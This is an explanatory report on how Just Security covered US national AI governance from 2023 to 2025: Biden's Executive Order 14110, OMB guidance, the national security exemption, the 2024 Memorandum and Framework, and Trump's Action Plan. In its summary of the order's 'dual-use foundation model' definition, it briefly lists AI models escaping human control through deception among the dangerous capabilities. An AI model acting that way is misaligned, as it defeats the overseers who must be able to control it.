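# Just Security's coverage of US national AI governance from Biden to Trump, 2023 to 2025

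## What Just Security is and how it organised its AI coverage

Just Security is an online forum on national security, foreign policy, democracy and rights, based at New York University School of Law. From 2023 to 2025 it published more than ninety articles and podcast episodes on artificial intelligence. During that period, President Joe Biden's administration wrote the US government's first broad set of rules for AI, largely by executive order, a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. President Donald Trump cancelled the central order in January 2025 and issued his own AI plan that July.

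Just Security launched in September 2013, according to Michael Orey's *Broadening the Conversation* (2022), which names Ryan Goodman, a law professor at the university, as a co-founder. Orey is the law school's public affairs director, and his account is flattering but useful on the early years. The site's first large subject was the American use of drones for targeted killing. It published human rights scholars who questioned the strikes' legality alongside Harold Koh, who had been the State Department's top lawyer in President Obama's first term. The law school's Reiss Center on Law and Security has housed the site since 2018 and calls it editorially independent. Since 2020 Goodman has edited it with Tess Bridgeman, a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates defence and foreign policy.

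Most of the writing comes from outside contributors. The site's self-description, reproduced on its Policy Commons page, lists them as people with government experience, academics, civil society practitioners and people directly affected by national security policies. The site adds a disclaimer that each author writes in a personal capacity and that the views expressed are the author's alone, not the editors'.

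Just Security had no position of its own on Biden's order or Trump's plan, and its authors took conflicting positions. The editors chose which subjects to take up, whom to ask and what format to publish in, and "coverage" here means those choices. An expert roundup collects short signed reactions to one event from several specialists and puts their disagreements on a single page, whereas an article by one author may leave the other side out. The site also runs podcasts, interviews, short explainers and digests of other people's proposals.

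Just Security's editors bring an outlook to its coverage. According to Orey, Goodman, Bridgeman and a colleague wrote in November 2020 that under Biden the site would hold those in power accountable and watch for executive overreach. That commits them more to examining the use of power than to reaching a particular conclusion about it, but it is relevant to any count of the subjects the site covers.

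### The four federal actions

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Two days later, Just Security published *Biden’s Executive Order on AI Gives Sweeping Mandate to DHS*, by Justin Hendrix, which describes the duties the order gave the Department of Homeland Security. Tech Policy Press, which Hendrix edits, co-published the piece as *White House Executive Order on AI Gives Sweeping Mandate to DHS*. On 6 November, Just Security published a roundup, *Experts React* (2023), to which the editors later added more contributions.

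The order left most military and intelligence uses of AI to a later document, the National Security Memorandum on AI (the Memorandum), which the White House released on 24 October 2024. Just Security's main response, published a day later, was again a roundup, *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*. The editors asked each contributor whether the Memorandum addressed the key concerns, what the next administration should do with it, how American efforts compared with those of other countries and what work remained. Keith Dear, a former adviser to the British prime minister on defence, wrote about the race with China. Faiza Patel, who directs the liberty and national security programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, wrote about secrecy.

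Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and signed a replacement on 23 January, according to Fudan University's account of his AI policy. The replacement called for a plan, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reports that officials spent 180 days on it. They released the AI Action Plan (the Action Plan) on 23 July 2025. Just Security published a preview on 18 July, a podcast on 24 July and then *Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, by Sam Winter-Levy, who had already written for the site on chip exports.

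Neither the site's AI archive nor its dated list, *Emerging technology*, includes an article on the revocation. In the days after 20 January, the site published pieces on chip exports, AI at the Department of Homeland Security and Stargate, a private data-centre project that Trump announced at the White House. It also opened *Collection* (2025), a running guide to the new president's first actions. The nearest article to one on the revocation was *The AI Presidency* (December 2024), published five weeks before it, in which Brianna Rosen, a senior fellow at the site, noted Trump's campaign promise to repeal the order and considered what might survive.

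| Date | Federal action | Main Just Security article |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Hendrix, 1 November 2023 |
| 24 October 2024 | The White House releases the Memorandum | Expert roundup, 25 October 2024 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | None in the archive; Rosen wrote ahead of it, 16 December 2024 |
| 23 July 2025 | The Trump administration releases the Action Plan | Winter-Levy, 25 July 2025 |

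### The symposium, the series and the initiative

Just Security published much of its coverage without waiting for a federal action. On 18 October 2023, twelve days before Biden signed the order, Rosen opened a symposium on AI governance, a set of articles that the site released over several weeks. Rosen had worked on national security in the Obama White House, but the theme was not especially American. *Introduction to Symposium Governing Artificial Intelligence* refers to recent proposals from the United States, the United Kingdom and the G7 group of rich democracies, then discusses what Rosen calls "AI power", the capacity of AI to shape people's prospects, options and attitudes. Rosen wrote that a small group of countries and companies controls the hardware and data behind advanced models and also dominates the debate over how to govern them. The contributors were to ask who may legitimately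 exercise this power, and under what limits.

The introduction lists six articles, none of which mentions Executive Order 14110 in its title. Three appeared before the order. Simon Chesterman argued that AI's problems require either global cooperation or a crisis that makes the need for it obvious. Gavin Wilde wrote about how states read each other's intentions when AI is involved, and John Zerilli wrote about the automation of public services. The other three came out between 13 November 2023 and 4 January 2024, according to Just Security's running list. They covered AI and democracy, international law as a starting point for governance, and what it takes to be a global leader in AI.

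The series "Tech Policy under Trump 2.0" began with Rosen's December 2024 article. An early copy of its contents page, Just Security's *Tech Policy under Trump 2.0 Series*, lists thirteen items, the latest from the end of July 2025, and a later copy lists eighteen. Five of the thirteen concern the Action Plan: the preview, the podcast, Winter-Levy's assessment, a constitutional analysis and a digest of proposals that outside groups sent to the White House. Three deal with chip exports or China. The rest include pieces on border surveillance, Stargate, the risk of a public backlash after an AI disaster and, despite the series' name, an executive order on cybersecurity that Biden issued shortly before leaving office.

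On 6 January 2025, two weeks before the inauguration, the editors announced a standing initiative on the subject. *Announcing Just Security’s Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Initiative* (Bridgeman and Goodman, 2025) named Rosen as its first director. The initiative's stated aims were to analyse rigorously how fast-moving technology affects security, democracy, foreign policy and rights, and to get technologists and policymakers talking to each other. To support the second aim, Just Security planned a series of talks with officials, industry leaders and academics. The initiative's partner was the Blavatnik School of Government at the University of Oxford, where Rosen also held a post.

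Rosen contributed more each year, and by 2025 her contributions were mostly podcasts. Her name appears on three entries in the archive for 2023, four for 2024 and seven for 2025. The 2023 entries are all articles she wrote alone. Five of the 2025 entries are podcast episodes, in most of which she interviews someone else, and she wrote the other two with a colleague, Clara Apt.

### Counting the archive

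The AI archive is the fullest record of Just Security's AI coverage. The site describes it as a catalogue of its AI articles since 2020, sorted into general categories for policymakers, academics, industry and the public, and the editors still add to it. Nearly every entry has an author and a date, so readers can roughly measure how the emphasis changed over time.

Each entry from 2023 to 2025 counts once, in the year it came out, and podcast episodes count the same as articles. An entry belongs under "chips, export controls or China" if its title shows that its main subject is the supply of advanced chips, export controls (rules that restrict sales abroad of these chips and the equipment used to make them) or the international race for AI leadership, in which China is the main rival. An article on China's domestic regulation of open-source AI does not belong there. Patel's count includes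 only articles that name her as an author.

| Entries in the AI archive | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 23 | 32 | 38 |
| Mainly chips, export controls or competition with China | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Faiza Patel as an author | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Podcast episodes | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Chips, export controls and China rose from about 4 per cent of entries in 2023 to 13 per cent in 2024 and 32 per cent in 2025. Patel's share fell from 17 per cent to 13 and then to 3 over the same years. The change began before inauguration day. Three of the four 2024 entries on competition date from mid-September or later, one of them from before the November election.

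Classifying by title involves some judgement. The count includes "Rethinking the Global AI Race" (July 2025), which a stricter reader might leave out. A cruder test avoids this problem by counting only titles that contain the words "chip", "export control", "China" or "Chinese". It gives smaller numbers but the same trend, with none for 2023, one for 2024 and eight for 2025.

The archive also has gaps. The site has a separate category page for AI, *AI & Emerging Technology*, and the April 2025 copy of that page includes an article missing from the archive, on how the United States and China compete to promote their digital visions. A copy from late 2025 includes three more missing entries: an article on export controls in trade policy, another on a technology deal between the United States and the United Kingdom, and a podcast episode with Senator Elissa Slotkin on national security. Adding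 these four would bring the 2025 figure to fourteen out of forty-two, or 33 per cent. A November 2023 article on the American programme for screening investment abroad, which is aimed at Chinese chips and AI among other things, appears in the site's running list but not in the archive. Adding it would double the 2023 figure from one to two. Differences of one or two articles are therefore not reliable.

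A few dates in the archive are also wrong. It dates a podcast on the Paris AI summit to February 2024, but the host mentions Vice President JD Vance, who took office in January 2025. Another entry's year is printed as "224". The count uses the corrected years. The roundup on Biden's order carries the date of its update, 14 November 2023, rather than its first publication eight days earlier, but this does not affect a count by year.

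Patel's byline captures only part of Just Security's civil liberties coverage. She also contributed to the 2023 and 2024 roundups, which the archive credits to an editor and to the site. Counting those, she appeared five times in each year. The site continued to cover civil liberties when she wrote less. In January 2025, Spencer Reynolds and Rachel Levinson-Waldman wrote about the Department of Homeland Security's disclosures about its AI. Reynolds had co-written an article on the department with Patel the year before. Petra Molnar also wrote about surveillance technology at the border that January. Patel's only article of 2025 was about the State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme and its threat to free speech, and in July 2026 she published two more articles, both on surveillance.

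A count of articles also cannot separate editors' preferences from the effect of events. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones, and the site ran an article and a podcast on it within two days of each other in early February. Other pieces followed government decisions on chips, including a worldwide export rule issued in Biden's last days in office and Trump's sales to the Gulf states. Without the two DeepSeek entries, the 2025 figure is ten out of thirty-six, or 28 per cent, still about twice the previous year's share.

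## Executive Order 14110 and its national security exemption

Executive Order 14110 required the largest AI developers to tell the government what they were building, and directed federal agencies to prepare for AI and control their own use of it. Just Security's contributors wrote mostly about the agencies and argued hardest about which of them could avoid the new controls.

### What the order required

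Section 4.2 of the order's official text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set reporting requirements for any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers large general-purpose models that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks include helping non-experts to make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception. Companies had to report their training activities, who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), their security measures, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour.

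Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters above a threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report those too. A cluster at that threshold would need about eleven and a half days at full theoretical speed to reach 10²⁶ operations. Section 4.2 did not require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model. Biden based the requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence.

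Section 10.1 gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 150 days to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI. OMB's director, Shalanda Young, published a draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), two days after the order. She issued the final version on the deadline, 28 March 2024. Each agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer and apply minimum safeguards to any AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had to stop using any system that could not meet the safeguards by a set date, unless they obtained an extension or their Chief AI Officer granted a waiver.

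Section 10.1(i) of the order exempted AI used as a component of a national security system from the guidance. Such a system is, broadly, a government system for intelligence, code-breaking, military command or weapons. Section 4.8 gave White House officials 270 days to draft what became the Memorandum, which was to address these systems and other military and intelligence uses of AI. It had to include risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, "in appropriate contexts", of foreigners.

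### Homeland Security's tasks and its record

Hendrix thought the order could be "read primarily as a national security order". He pointed to the new responsibilities it gave to the secretaries of homeland security, defence and state and to the director of national intelligence. He thought the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had perhaps the longest list. These are the main tasks he picked out, with the deadlines from the order's text.

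| Task for DHS | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Assess whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and report to the president | 180 days |
| Work the government's voluntary AI risk framework into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure | 180 days |
| Run a pilot project that uses AI to find and fix software vulnerabilities | 180 days |
| Set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on critical infrastructure | None |
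| Design stress tests for the screening of synthetic DNA orders | 180 days after the White House science office sets the screening framework |
| Clarify and modernise immigration routes for AI experts | 180 days |
| Create a programme against the theft of AI-related intellectual property | 180 days |

Hendrix sometimes overstated DHS's role. He wrote that its secretary would lead the assessment of AI risks to critical infrastructure, but under section 4.3 the agencies that regulate each sector made those assessments and sent them to DHS. He also described the software pilot as a search for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, but it concerned the government's own software and networks. His broader reading of the order is easier to defend, because its main requirement for AI companies relied on defence legislation. But the order also had long sections on workers, consumers, privacy and civil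 rights, which could reasonably support a different reading.

Hendrix was uneasy about DHS's own record with AI. The department had promised to be an "early and aggressive" adopter of the technology. He cited a Brennan Center report that found too little transparency in DHS's automated immigration and customs systems, and news reports of a facial recognition app that failed for Black users. He wrote that DHS would perhaps have to improve its own record before it could reliably lead others. Eleven days before the order, Just Security had already published an article by Rachel Levinson-Waldman and José Guillermo Gutiérrez that urged DHS to overhaul its "flawed automated systems".

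In early 2025, DHS's inspector general praised the department for appointing a chief AI officer and taking stock of how its component agencies used AI, but found 20 areas that needed work, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). The findings fit Hendrix's concern about DHS's readiness, though they don't settle whether the department did its work for other agencies badly.

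### The arguments in the November 2023 roundup

Hendrix repeated his national security reading in Just Security's November 2023 roundup. Paul Barrett, deputy director of a human rights centre at New York University's business school, liked much of the order but had a different complaint. He thought the administration had tried to address almost every imaginable AI risk and failed to rank them. He wanted it to deal first with harms people already faced, such as deepfakes, political misinformation and fraud, and spend less effort on speculative threats to human survival.

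The order's text gives Barrett's criticism some support. The Commerce Department had 90 days to impose the reporting duty, which was aimed at models that might help someone build a weapon or might evade human control. Section 4.5 gave the department 240 days to write a report on deepfakes and other synthetic content, and up to another 180 to develop guidance. The criticism is harder to apply to the OMB guidance, whose safeguards dealt with ordinary decisions that agencies were already making about benefits, asylum and policing.

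Hendrix and Julie Owono, executive director of the digital rights group Internet Sans Frontières and a member of Meta's Oversight Board, also disagreed about synthetic content. Hendrix expected that watermarks, which identify content as AI-made, and detection tools would never be reliable at scale. Owono hoped the order would force companies to make progress on establishing where content came from, which they had struggled to do. Section 2 of the order promised effective labelling so that Americans could tell when content was AI-generated, but section 4.5 only commissioned a study of the available methods and guidance on using them.

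Owono was the most enthusiastic of the five contributors. She saw the start of an era in which regulators kept up with technology companies. But she wrote that civil society groups and academics had helped the administration see the risks and deserved a bigger role in designing the solutions.

Bishop Garrison, a senior fellow at George Mason University's National Security Institute, feared that a Chief AI Officer in each agency would add a layer of bureaucracy and start turf wars, since many agencies already had offices with the authority to oversee AI programmes. He and Barrett agreed that the order's greatest weakness was that a later president could reverse it. Barrett added that even while it lasted, it lacked the reach and enforcement powers of a good statute. Trump revoked the order within fifteen months of their warning.

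### Which systems could escape

Garrison and Faiza Patel both criticised the national security exemption in the roundup. Garrison thought the White House should have published rules for national security agencies alongside the civilian ones, or even earlier, and redacted only the most sensitive parts. Patel accepted that these agencies might need some adjustments to the process, but objected that the order did not even commit them to its principles and that it was unclear exactly what was exempt. An official had told a briefing that the exemption followed the definition of a national security system in federal law, but Patel pointed out that other statutes and executive orders could protect further systems.

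That December, she developed the argument with Patrick Toomey, deputy director of the American Civil Liberties Union's national security project, in *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* (2023). They argued that the order and the draft guidance "essentially exempt the national security apparatus", including large parts of DHS and the FBI. Systems that directly affected people inside the United States could therefore fall under weaker rules.

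Their DHS examples included the Automated Targeting System, which uses secret algorithms to pick out travellers for closer scrutiny, and the monitoring of Americans' social media posts by the department's intelligence office. DHS had also signed a $3.4 million contract for algorithms to search social media accounts for "pro-terrorist" sympathies. For the FBI, they cited facial recognition, including a contract with Clearview AI, which claimed to hold 30 billion photographs of faces taken from the internet. Police use of facial recognition had by then led to six reported false arrests of Black people.

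The guidance did not apply to any AI system that an agency classed as part of a national security system. Several of its requirements also did not apply to agencies in the intelligence community, which includes DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis and the FBI's intelligence branches.

The safeguards on scoring travellers depended on how the tool was classified. Young's draft told agencies to presume that AI affects rights if it produces risk assessments of people who intend to travel to the United States. Before using such a tool, DHS would have to write an impact assessment weighing its benefits against its risks, test it in realistic conditions and have officials who had not helped to develop it review the results. Once the tool was in use, DHS would have to monitor it, review it at least once a year and train the officers who relied on its scores. The Chief AI Officer could decide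 that the presumption did not apply, or waive a safeguard, but only on the basis of a documented risk assessment, and would have to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

If DHS classed the same tool as a component of a national security system, section 2(c) of the draft would remove all of these duties without a waiver. The score and the questioning at the airport could be the same. In December 2023 the memorandum that was supposed to fill the gap did not exist, so a traveller would have had to rely on whatever policies DHS had written for itself. Patel and Toomey argued that the rules let DHS try to class the Automated Targeting System this way, but they gave no evidence that it had done so.

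They wanted one baseline for the whole government, with narrow and public exceptions where a specific security need justified them. They also asked Congress for an independent overseer modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, and returned to the idea in 2024.

### The case for separate rules

OMB answered objections like these in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its response to public comments, when it issued the final guidance. It argued that it had to exclude national security systems because the order expressly did so and because the Advancing American AI Act, one of the two main statutes behind the guidance, imposed no requirements on the intelligence community. OMB added that the coming memorandum would have to include its own risk-management practices. It also said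 that agencies could not simply relabel a system as a national security system, because federal law limits the grounds for doing so and a relabelled system becomes subject to strict cybersecurity controls.

The legal argument explains OMB's decision but not the White House's, since Biden's own order had created the restriction. The point about cybersecurity is even weaker, because cybersecurity controls keep intruders out of a system but do nothing for a traveller whom the system scores wrongly. OMB's point about the limits in the statute is stronger, since they make wholesale relabelling less likely than critics feared. When some commenters asked about systems that serve both intelligence and ordinary enforcement, OMB recorded the question but left the exemption unchanged.

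Patel and Toomey were also answering executives and former officials who had spoken alongside them at a closed Senate forum on AI and national security on 6 December 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 participants, including the heads of the defence technology companies Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI. Patel and Toomey reported that most participants urged national security agencies to adopt AI quickly. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023), Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer reported agreement that American leadership in AI could greatly strengthen national security and that keeping it would take heavy investment in the defence AI industry.

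That argument supports speed and money, but it supports separate rules only if the OMB safeguards would slow agencies down enough to matter or reveal too much. Some commenters on the draft guidance made the second argument, warning that public inventories and compliance plans could help hostile actors. That risk is a good reason to keep some details secret, but a much weaker reason to skip testing, since an agency can test without publishing the results.

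### How the rules worked in practice

A week before the final guidance, a House subcommittee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI". Its Republican chairwoman, Nancy Mace, objected to making companies hand over sensitive data under emergency powers with no end date. She called this use of the Defense Production Act "quite frankly illegal", The Washington Times (2024) reported. *House Meeting on White House AI Overreach Highlights Congressional Inaction* (2024), by Melanie Geller and Julian Melendi, responded that everyone at the hearing agreed Congress had failed to regulate AI, and that this failure had pushed the president and the states to act. Their argument helps explain why Biden acted alone but does not answer Mace's legal point, because inaction by Congress does not widen the powers in an old statute. The OMB guidance was less open to this objection, since Congress had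 passed two laws telling OMB to write such rules.

Two articles in May 2024 discussed whether agencies would follow the guidance. In *As DHS Implements New AI Technologies, It Must Overcome Old Shortcomings*, Spencer Reynolds and Patel proposed that DHS voluntarily give up the exemption. Its secretary could require the intelligence office and every national security system in the department to meet the OMB standards anyway. They also wanted DHS to refuse waivers for any new technology and to stop having one person serve as both Chief AI Officer and Chief Information Officer, because that person might put delivering technology ahead of restraining it.

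Unlike Garrison, who had feared too much bureaucracy, Amos Toh and Ivey Dyson feared too little in *The Nuts and Bolts of Enforcing AI Guardrails*. DHS had requested $9.9 million for its Chief AI Officer's office, less than 0.01 per cent of its total budget request of $107 billion. They also identified a loophole unrelated to national security. The safeguards for rights applied only where an AI system's output was "a principal basis" for a decision, and each agency judged that for itself. A New York City law requiring employers to audit hiring software for bias had left them a similar judgement. Researchers at Cornell University checked 391 employers and found that fewer than 5 per cent had posted an audit.

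DHS's inventory of its AI, published in December 2024, confirmed much of this. In *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* (2025), Levinson-Waldman and Reynolds credited the department with listing 158 active uses, up from 67 in the 2023 inventory. DHS classed only 39 of them as affecting rights or safety. It first presumed that every immigration use affected rights, then reversed that in many cases, apparently because a human reviewed the output. The 39 do not include a system that detects people at the border so that agents can find and detain them.

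The new rules had some effect. DHS's Chief AI Officer found that immigration officials were not sufficiently testing for bias in the "Hurricane Score", which predicts whether a migrant will abscond. Further tests found no demographic bias, and the officials agreed to keep testing.

DHS listed its passenger targeting software, which feeds the Automated Targeting System, in the public inventory. Patel and Toomey had feared that the scoring of travellers would be treated as exempt. But Levinson-Waldman and Reynolds found that the border agency withheld the software's risks and the steps it had taken to address them, using a stock statement that the information might be "law enforcement sensitive". The agency used the same wording for a third of all deployed DHS systems classed as affecting rights or safety. The exemption most clearly affected the Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which had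 developed AI tools and might already have been using them, including on Americans' social media posts. As part of the intelligence community, the office came under the Memorandum's rules, which did not require public disclosure, and none of its tools appeared in the inventory.

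## The 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI

White House officials spent the year after Executive Order 14110 negotiating the Memorandum with the agencies. In that time, Just Security published three articles on what it should contain.

### What the authors asked for

On 4 April 2024, Patel and Toomey made four requests in Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for a narrow definition of a national security system, with public criteria and examples, because the FBI and DHS mix intelligence work with policing and immigration. They also wanted every agency to list its AI systems that meet the definition and explain why each one qualifies, so that OMB, the Defense Department or the Director of National Intelligence could check the decision. Agencies would have to publish key documents on unclassified systems, such as impact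 assessments and legal memos, and review the same kinds of documents on classified systems for release. Agencies would also issue annual public reports on error rates, data and the effects on people in the United States.

Patel and Toomey pointed out that declassification reviews already worked elsewhere. Officials must review significant opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on surveillance in secret, and release as much as practicable. The published opinions describe surveillance programmes and the agencies' breaches of the rules. This is good evidence that agencies can publish legal reasoning, but weaker evidence that they can publish test results, which might show an adversary how to evade a system.

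*An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, published on 26 April, developed Patel and Toomey's earlier idea of an overseer modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (the Board). The Board dates from 2007 and has access to classified documents. Its reports had helped the public understand the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' call records. But Patel and Toomey thought the Board was too small to oversee all national security AI, and that its counterterrorism remit was too narrow because it could leave out AI used in counterintelligence. At the end of 2023 the Board had 25 staff, only one identified as a technologist. Its budget was $12.3 million, compared with $214.9 million for DHS's inspector general. Only the chair worked full time, and vacancies had often stopped the Board from operating.

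They asked Congress to expand the Board or create a new body with authority over all AI in national security systems. Its full-time members would have access to training data and models, and could recommend that an agency stop using a system if the need for it did not meaningfully outweigh the risks.

In *The Double Black Box* (August 2024), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, wrote about agencies that make decisions in secret using AI systems whose reasoning even their users cannot follow. She described a problem that disclosure could only partly solve, since a member of Congress with a security clearance might see the classified information and still not learn why an algorithm had picked out a target.

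Deeks therefore wanted several checks. Congress could regulate high-risk national security AI with a law modelled on the covert action statute, or at least require reports. The executive could review high-risk tools through an interagency process, as Presidents Obama and Biden had done for targeted killings. She also saw a role for allies, whose cooperation gives them leverage, and for technology companies, whose products shape what the agencies can use.

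### How the Memorandum and the Framework worked

Much of Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concerned building and using AI. Biden told agencies to attract foreign experts, plan computing facilities, protect AI companies from spies and speed up purchasing. The White House's companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the detailed limits. A committee of deputies at the National Security Council could amend the Framework without a new presidential memorandum. The rules applied to the intelligence agencies and any other agency that used AI in a national security system.

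The Framework prohibited nine uses of AI, some of them only under certain conditions. Agencies could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status or infer someone's religion from biometric data alone. They also had to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Other prohibitions did less to restrict agencies, because two covered only conduct that was already unlawful and another allowed AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike as long as the agency tested it rigorously and had trained staff oversee it.

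The Framework allowed high-impact uses of AI but required safeguards for them. It presumed a use to be high-impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced certain outcomes, such as whether an agency labelled someone a suspected terrorist. The category also included the uses on OMB's list of AI that affects rights or safety, but only if they took place in the United States, affected Americans or other "U.S. persons", or concerned immigration and entry. The OMB list therefore gave little protection to most foreigners abroad. A separate Pentagon directive continued to govern autonomous weapons.

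Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start applying the safeguards, most of which resembled OMB's. Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to assess and test it, check its data, look for bias and train its operators. The Framework required an independent evaluation only "to the extent practicable". An agency was not supposed to use a system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks.

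These rules filled much of the gap that Patel and Toomey had described in December 2023. For example, DHS's software for scoring travellers would now need an assessment and testing, even as part of a national security system, if its scores significantly influenced who could enter the country.

An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a safeguard for a particular system for up to a year at a time, after consulting civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials. The officer had to determine in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, do exceptionally grave damage to national security, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The last ground gave agencies the most room, because each would judge for itself which operations were critical.

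The Chief AI Officer had to report each waiver to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. Departments had to publish the total number of waivers each year and the number still active. Civil liberties officers had to describe every waiver in their annual reports, as far as secrecy allowed. The Framework gave no one outside the executive branch a say in granting waivers. It also made the officers who could waive the safeguards responsible for removing barriers to the use of AI.

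### How the result compared with the requests

| Request | What the Memorandum and the Framework provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Toomey: a clear public definition of a national security system | A reference to the existing law, with no new criteria or examples | Not met |
| Patel and Toomey: inventories of all national security AI, with a check on each classification | An annual inventory of high-impact uses, sent to the national security adviser, with no check on classification | Partly met |
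| Patel and Toomey: declassification reviews and release of key documents | No required reviews; departments' own rules to be public where feasible | Mostly not met |
| Patel and Toomey: annual public reports on performance and effects | Annual waiver totals and oversight reports, with no requirement to give error rates or numbers of people affected | Partly met |
| Patel and Toomey: an independent oversight body | Oversight by officials within each agency | Not met |
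| Deeks: reports to Congress on national security AI | No new reporting duty to Congress | Not met |
| Deeks: interagency review of high-risk tools | Review by each agency, with a group of Chief AI Officers to harmonise policies | Not met |

The missing definition weakened the other measures, because whether an agency had to follow the Framework or the more public OMB rules depended on that definition. Patel and Toomey had addressed their request for an oversight body mainly to Congress, and Biden could not have given a new body statutory powers by memorandum. He could have told agencies to share their inventories with the existing Board, as the pair had also suggested, but neither document mentions the Board.

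### Why the ban on targeting speech was easy to avoid

The first prohibited use was profiling, targeting or tracking people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights, including free speech. Patel and Toomey each argued in Just Security's roundup of 25 October 2024 that the word "solely" made this ban easy to avoid.

Suppose an intelligence office wants to monitor people who support racial justice protests. If it asks an AI system to flag everyone who posts in support of them, the ban applies. The office then limits the list to people who live near a federal monument and says it is protecting monuments. Nearly everyone on the new list is still there because of what they posted, but speech is no longer the only basis for choosing them. The example resembles a real dispute. In their article on the Board, Patel and Toomey wrote that the government had targeted racial justice protesters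 "under the guise of protecting federal monuments".

A stricter rule could prohibit flagging a person whom the system would not have flagged without the protected speech. Agencies could reasonably object that lawful public posts praising an attack can be a useful lead when other evidence points to a plot. But the Framework's wording permitted much more than that objection justifies, because even a trivial second factor was enough to avoid the ban.

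Patel noted that social media monitoring was on OMB's list, so within the United States it would normally count as high-impact. The office would have to assess and test the system or get a waiver, but it could still go ahead with the monitoring.

### The arguments in the October 2024 roundup

Nine contributors reacted within a day of the Memorandum's release. Deeks, Rosen and Brandon Pugh of the free-market R Street Institute described the Framework as still to come, although the White House had released it with the Memorandum. Patel, Toomey and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and former White House official, had read the Framework.

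Venkatasubramanian found the Framework more promising than the Memorandum. He was encouraged that the Framework listed prohibited uses at all, and that the list included systems that claim to detect emotions. He also liked the Framework's similarity to the OMB guidance and thought officials could update it easily as technology changed. Patel welcomed the requirement to check whether the data suited a tool's purpose. Deeks gave the administration "significant credit" for taking the threat to democratic values seriously, and Toomey approved of the new duties to track systems and test them for bias.

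Patel, Toomey, Rosen and Deeks all doubted that agencies could oversee themselves. Patel wrote that DHS already had a privacy office and a civil rights office, and that they had failed to stop religious profiling or intelligence reports on journalists. Rosen objected that the intelligence agencies would control waivers while "grading" their own homework, and she wanted a mandatory external board. Deeks was more open to internal checks. She thought the new governance boards might make officials justify their decisions to one another, but she still wanted Congress and close allies to examine how the Memorandum worked.

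Deeks also urged that the Framework set a high bar for waivers. The finished text required a written finding and quick reports to senior officials, which addressed part of her concern, but it did not include the interagency review she wanted for high-impact operations.

Toomey also objected that people harmed by a national security system would get no notice that an agency had used AI and no way to challenge the result, although the OMB guidance offered both for other federal uses. Toomey accepted that the timing of notice might have to vary, because notice can alert the target of an investigation. But the Framework called for notice to federal employees when AI contributed to an adverse decision about their jobs or their access to classified information, and for a route of appeal where practicable. The Framework thus evidently treated notice as workable in at least some secret settings.

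Pugh worried that the rules would be too restrictive. He argued that China would not respect American limits, so officials should keep checking that the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses did not rule out valuable ones. He named no such use, and the finished Framework's narrow prohibitions and waivers for critical operations give his worry little support. Agencies still had to assess and test every high-impact system before using it, which could have slowed them down.

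Bill Drexel, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought the Memorandum focused too heavily on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. He wrote that many of the most transformative military uses of AI had little to do with them. One of Deeks's examples from August, software that searches drone footage for threats, fits Drexel's description. Biden justified the focus by arguing that general-purpose systems might replace many specialised tools. They could both be right, because Biden was making a forecast and Drexel's evidence concerned what had worked so far. Drexel also wanted the United States to help poorer countries build their own AI industries, as China was offering to do.

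Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law at Liverpool John Moores University, called for binding treaties on military AI. The Memorandum instead endorsed a non-binding declaration that, he said, deals only with the law of armed conflict. Chengeta also criticised the Memorandum for not naming the relevant branches of international law. That is true of its section on international governance, but section 4.2 does name humanitarian and human rights law. Pugh's argument about China points to a practical difficulty with treaties, which restrain only the states that join and comply. Rosen thought the administration's own talk of winning a competition would make agreement with China harder.

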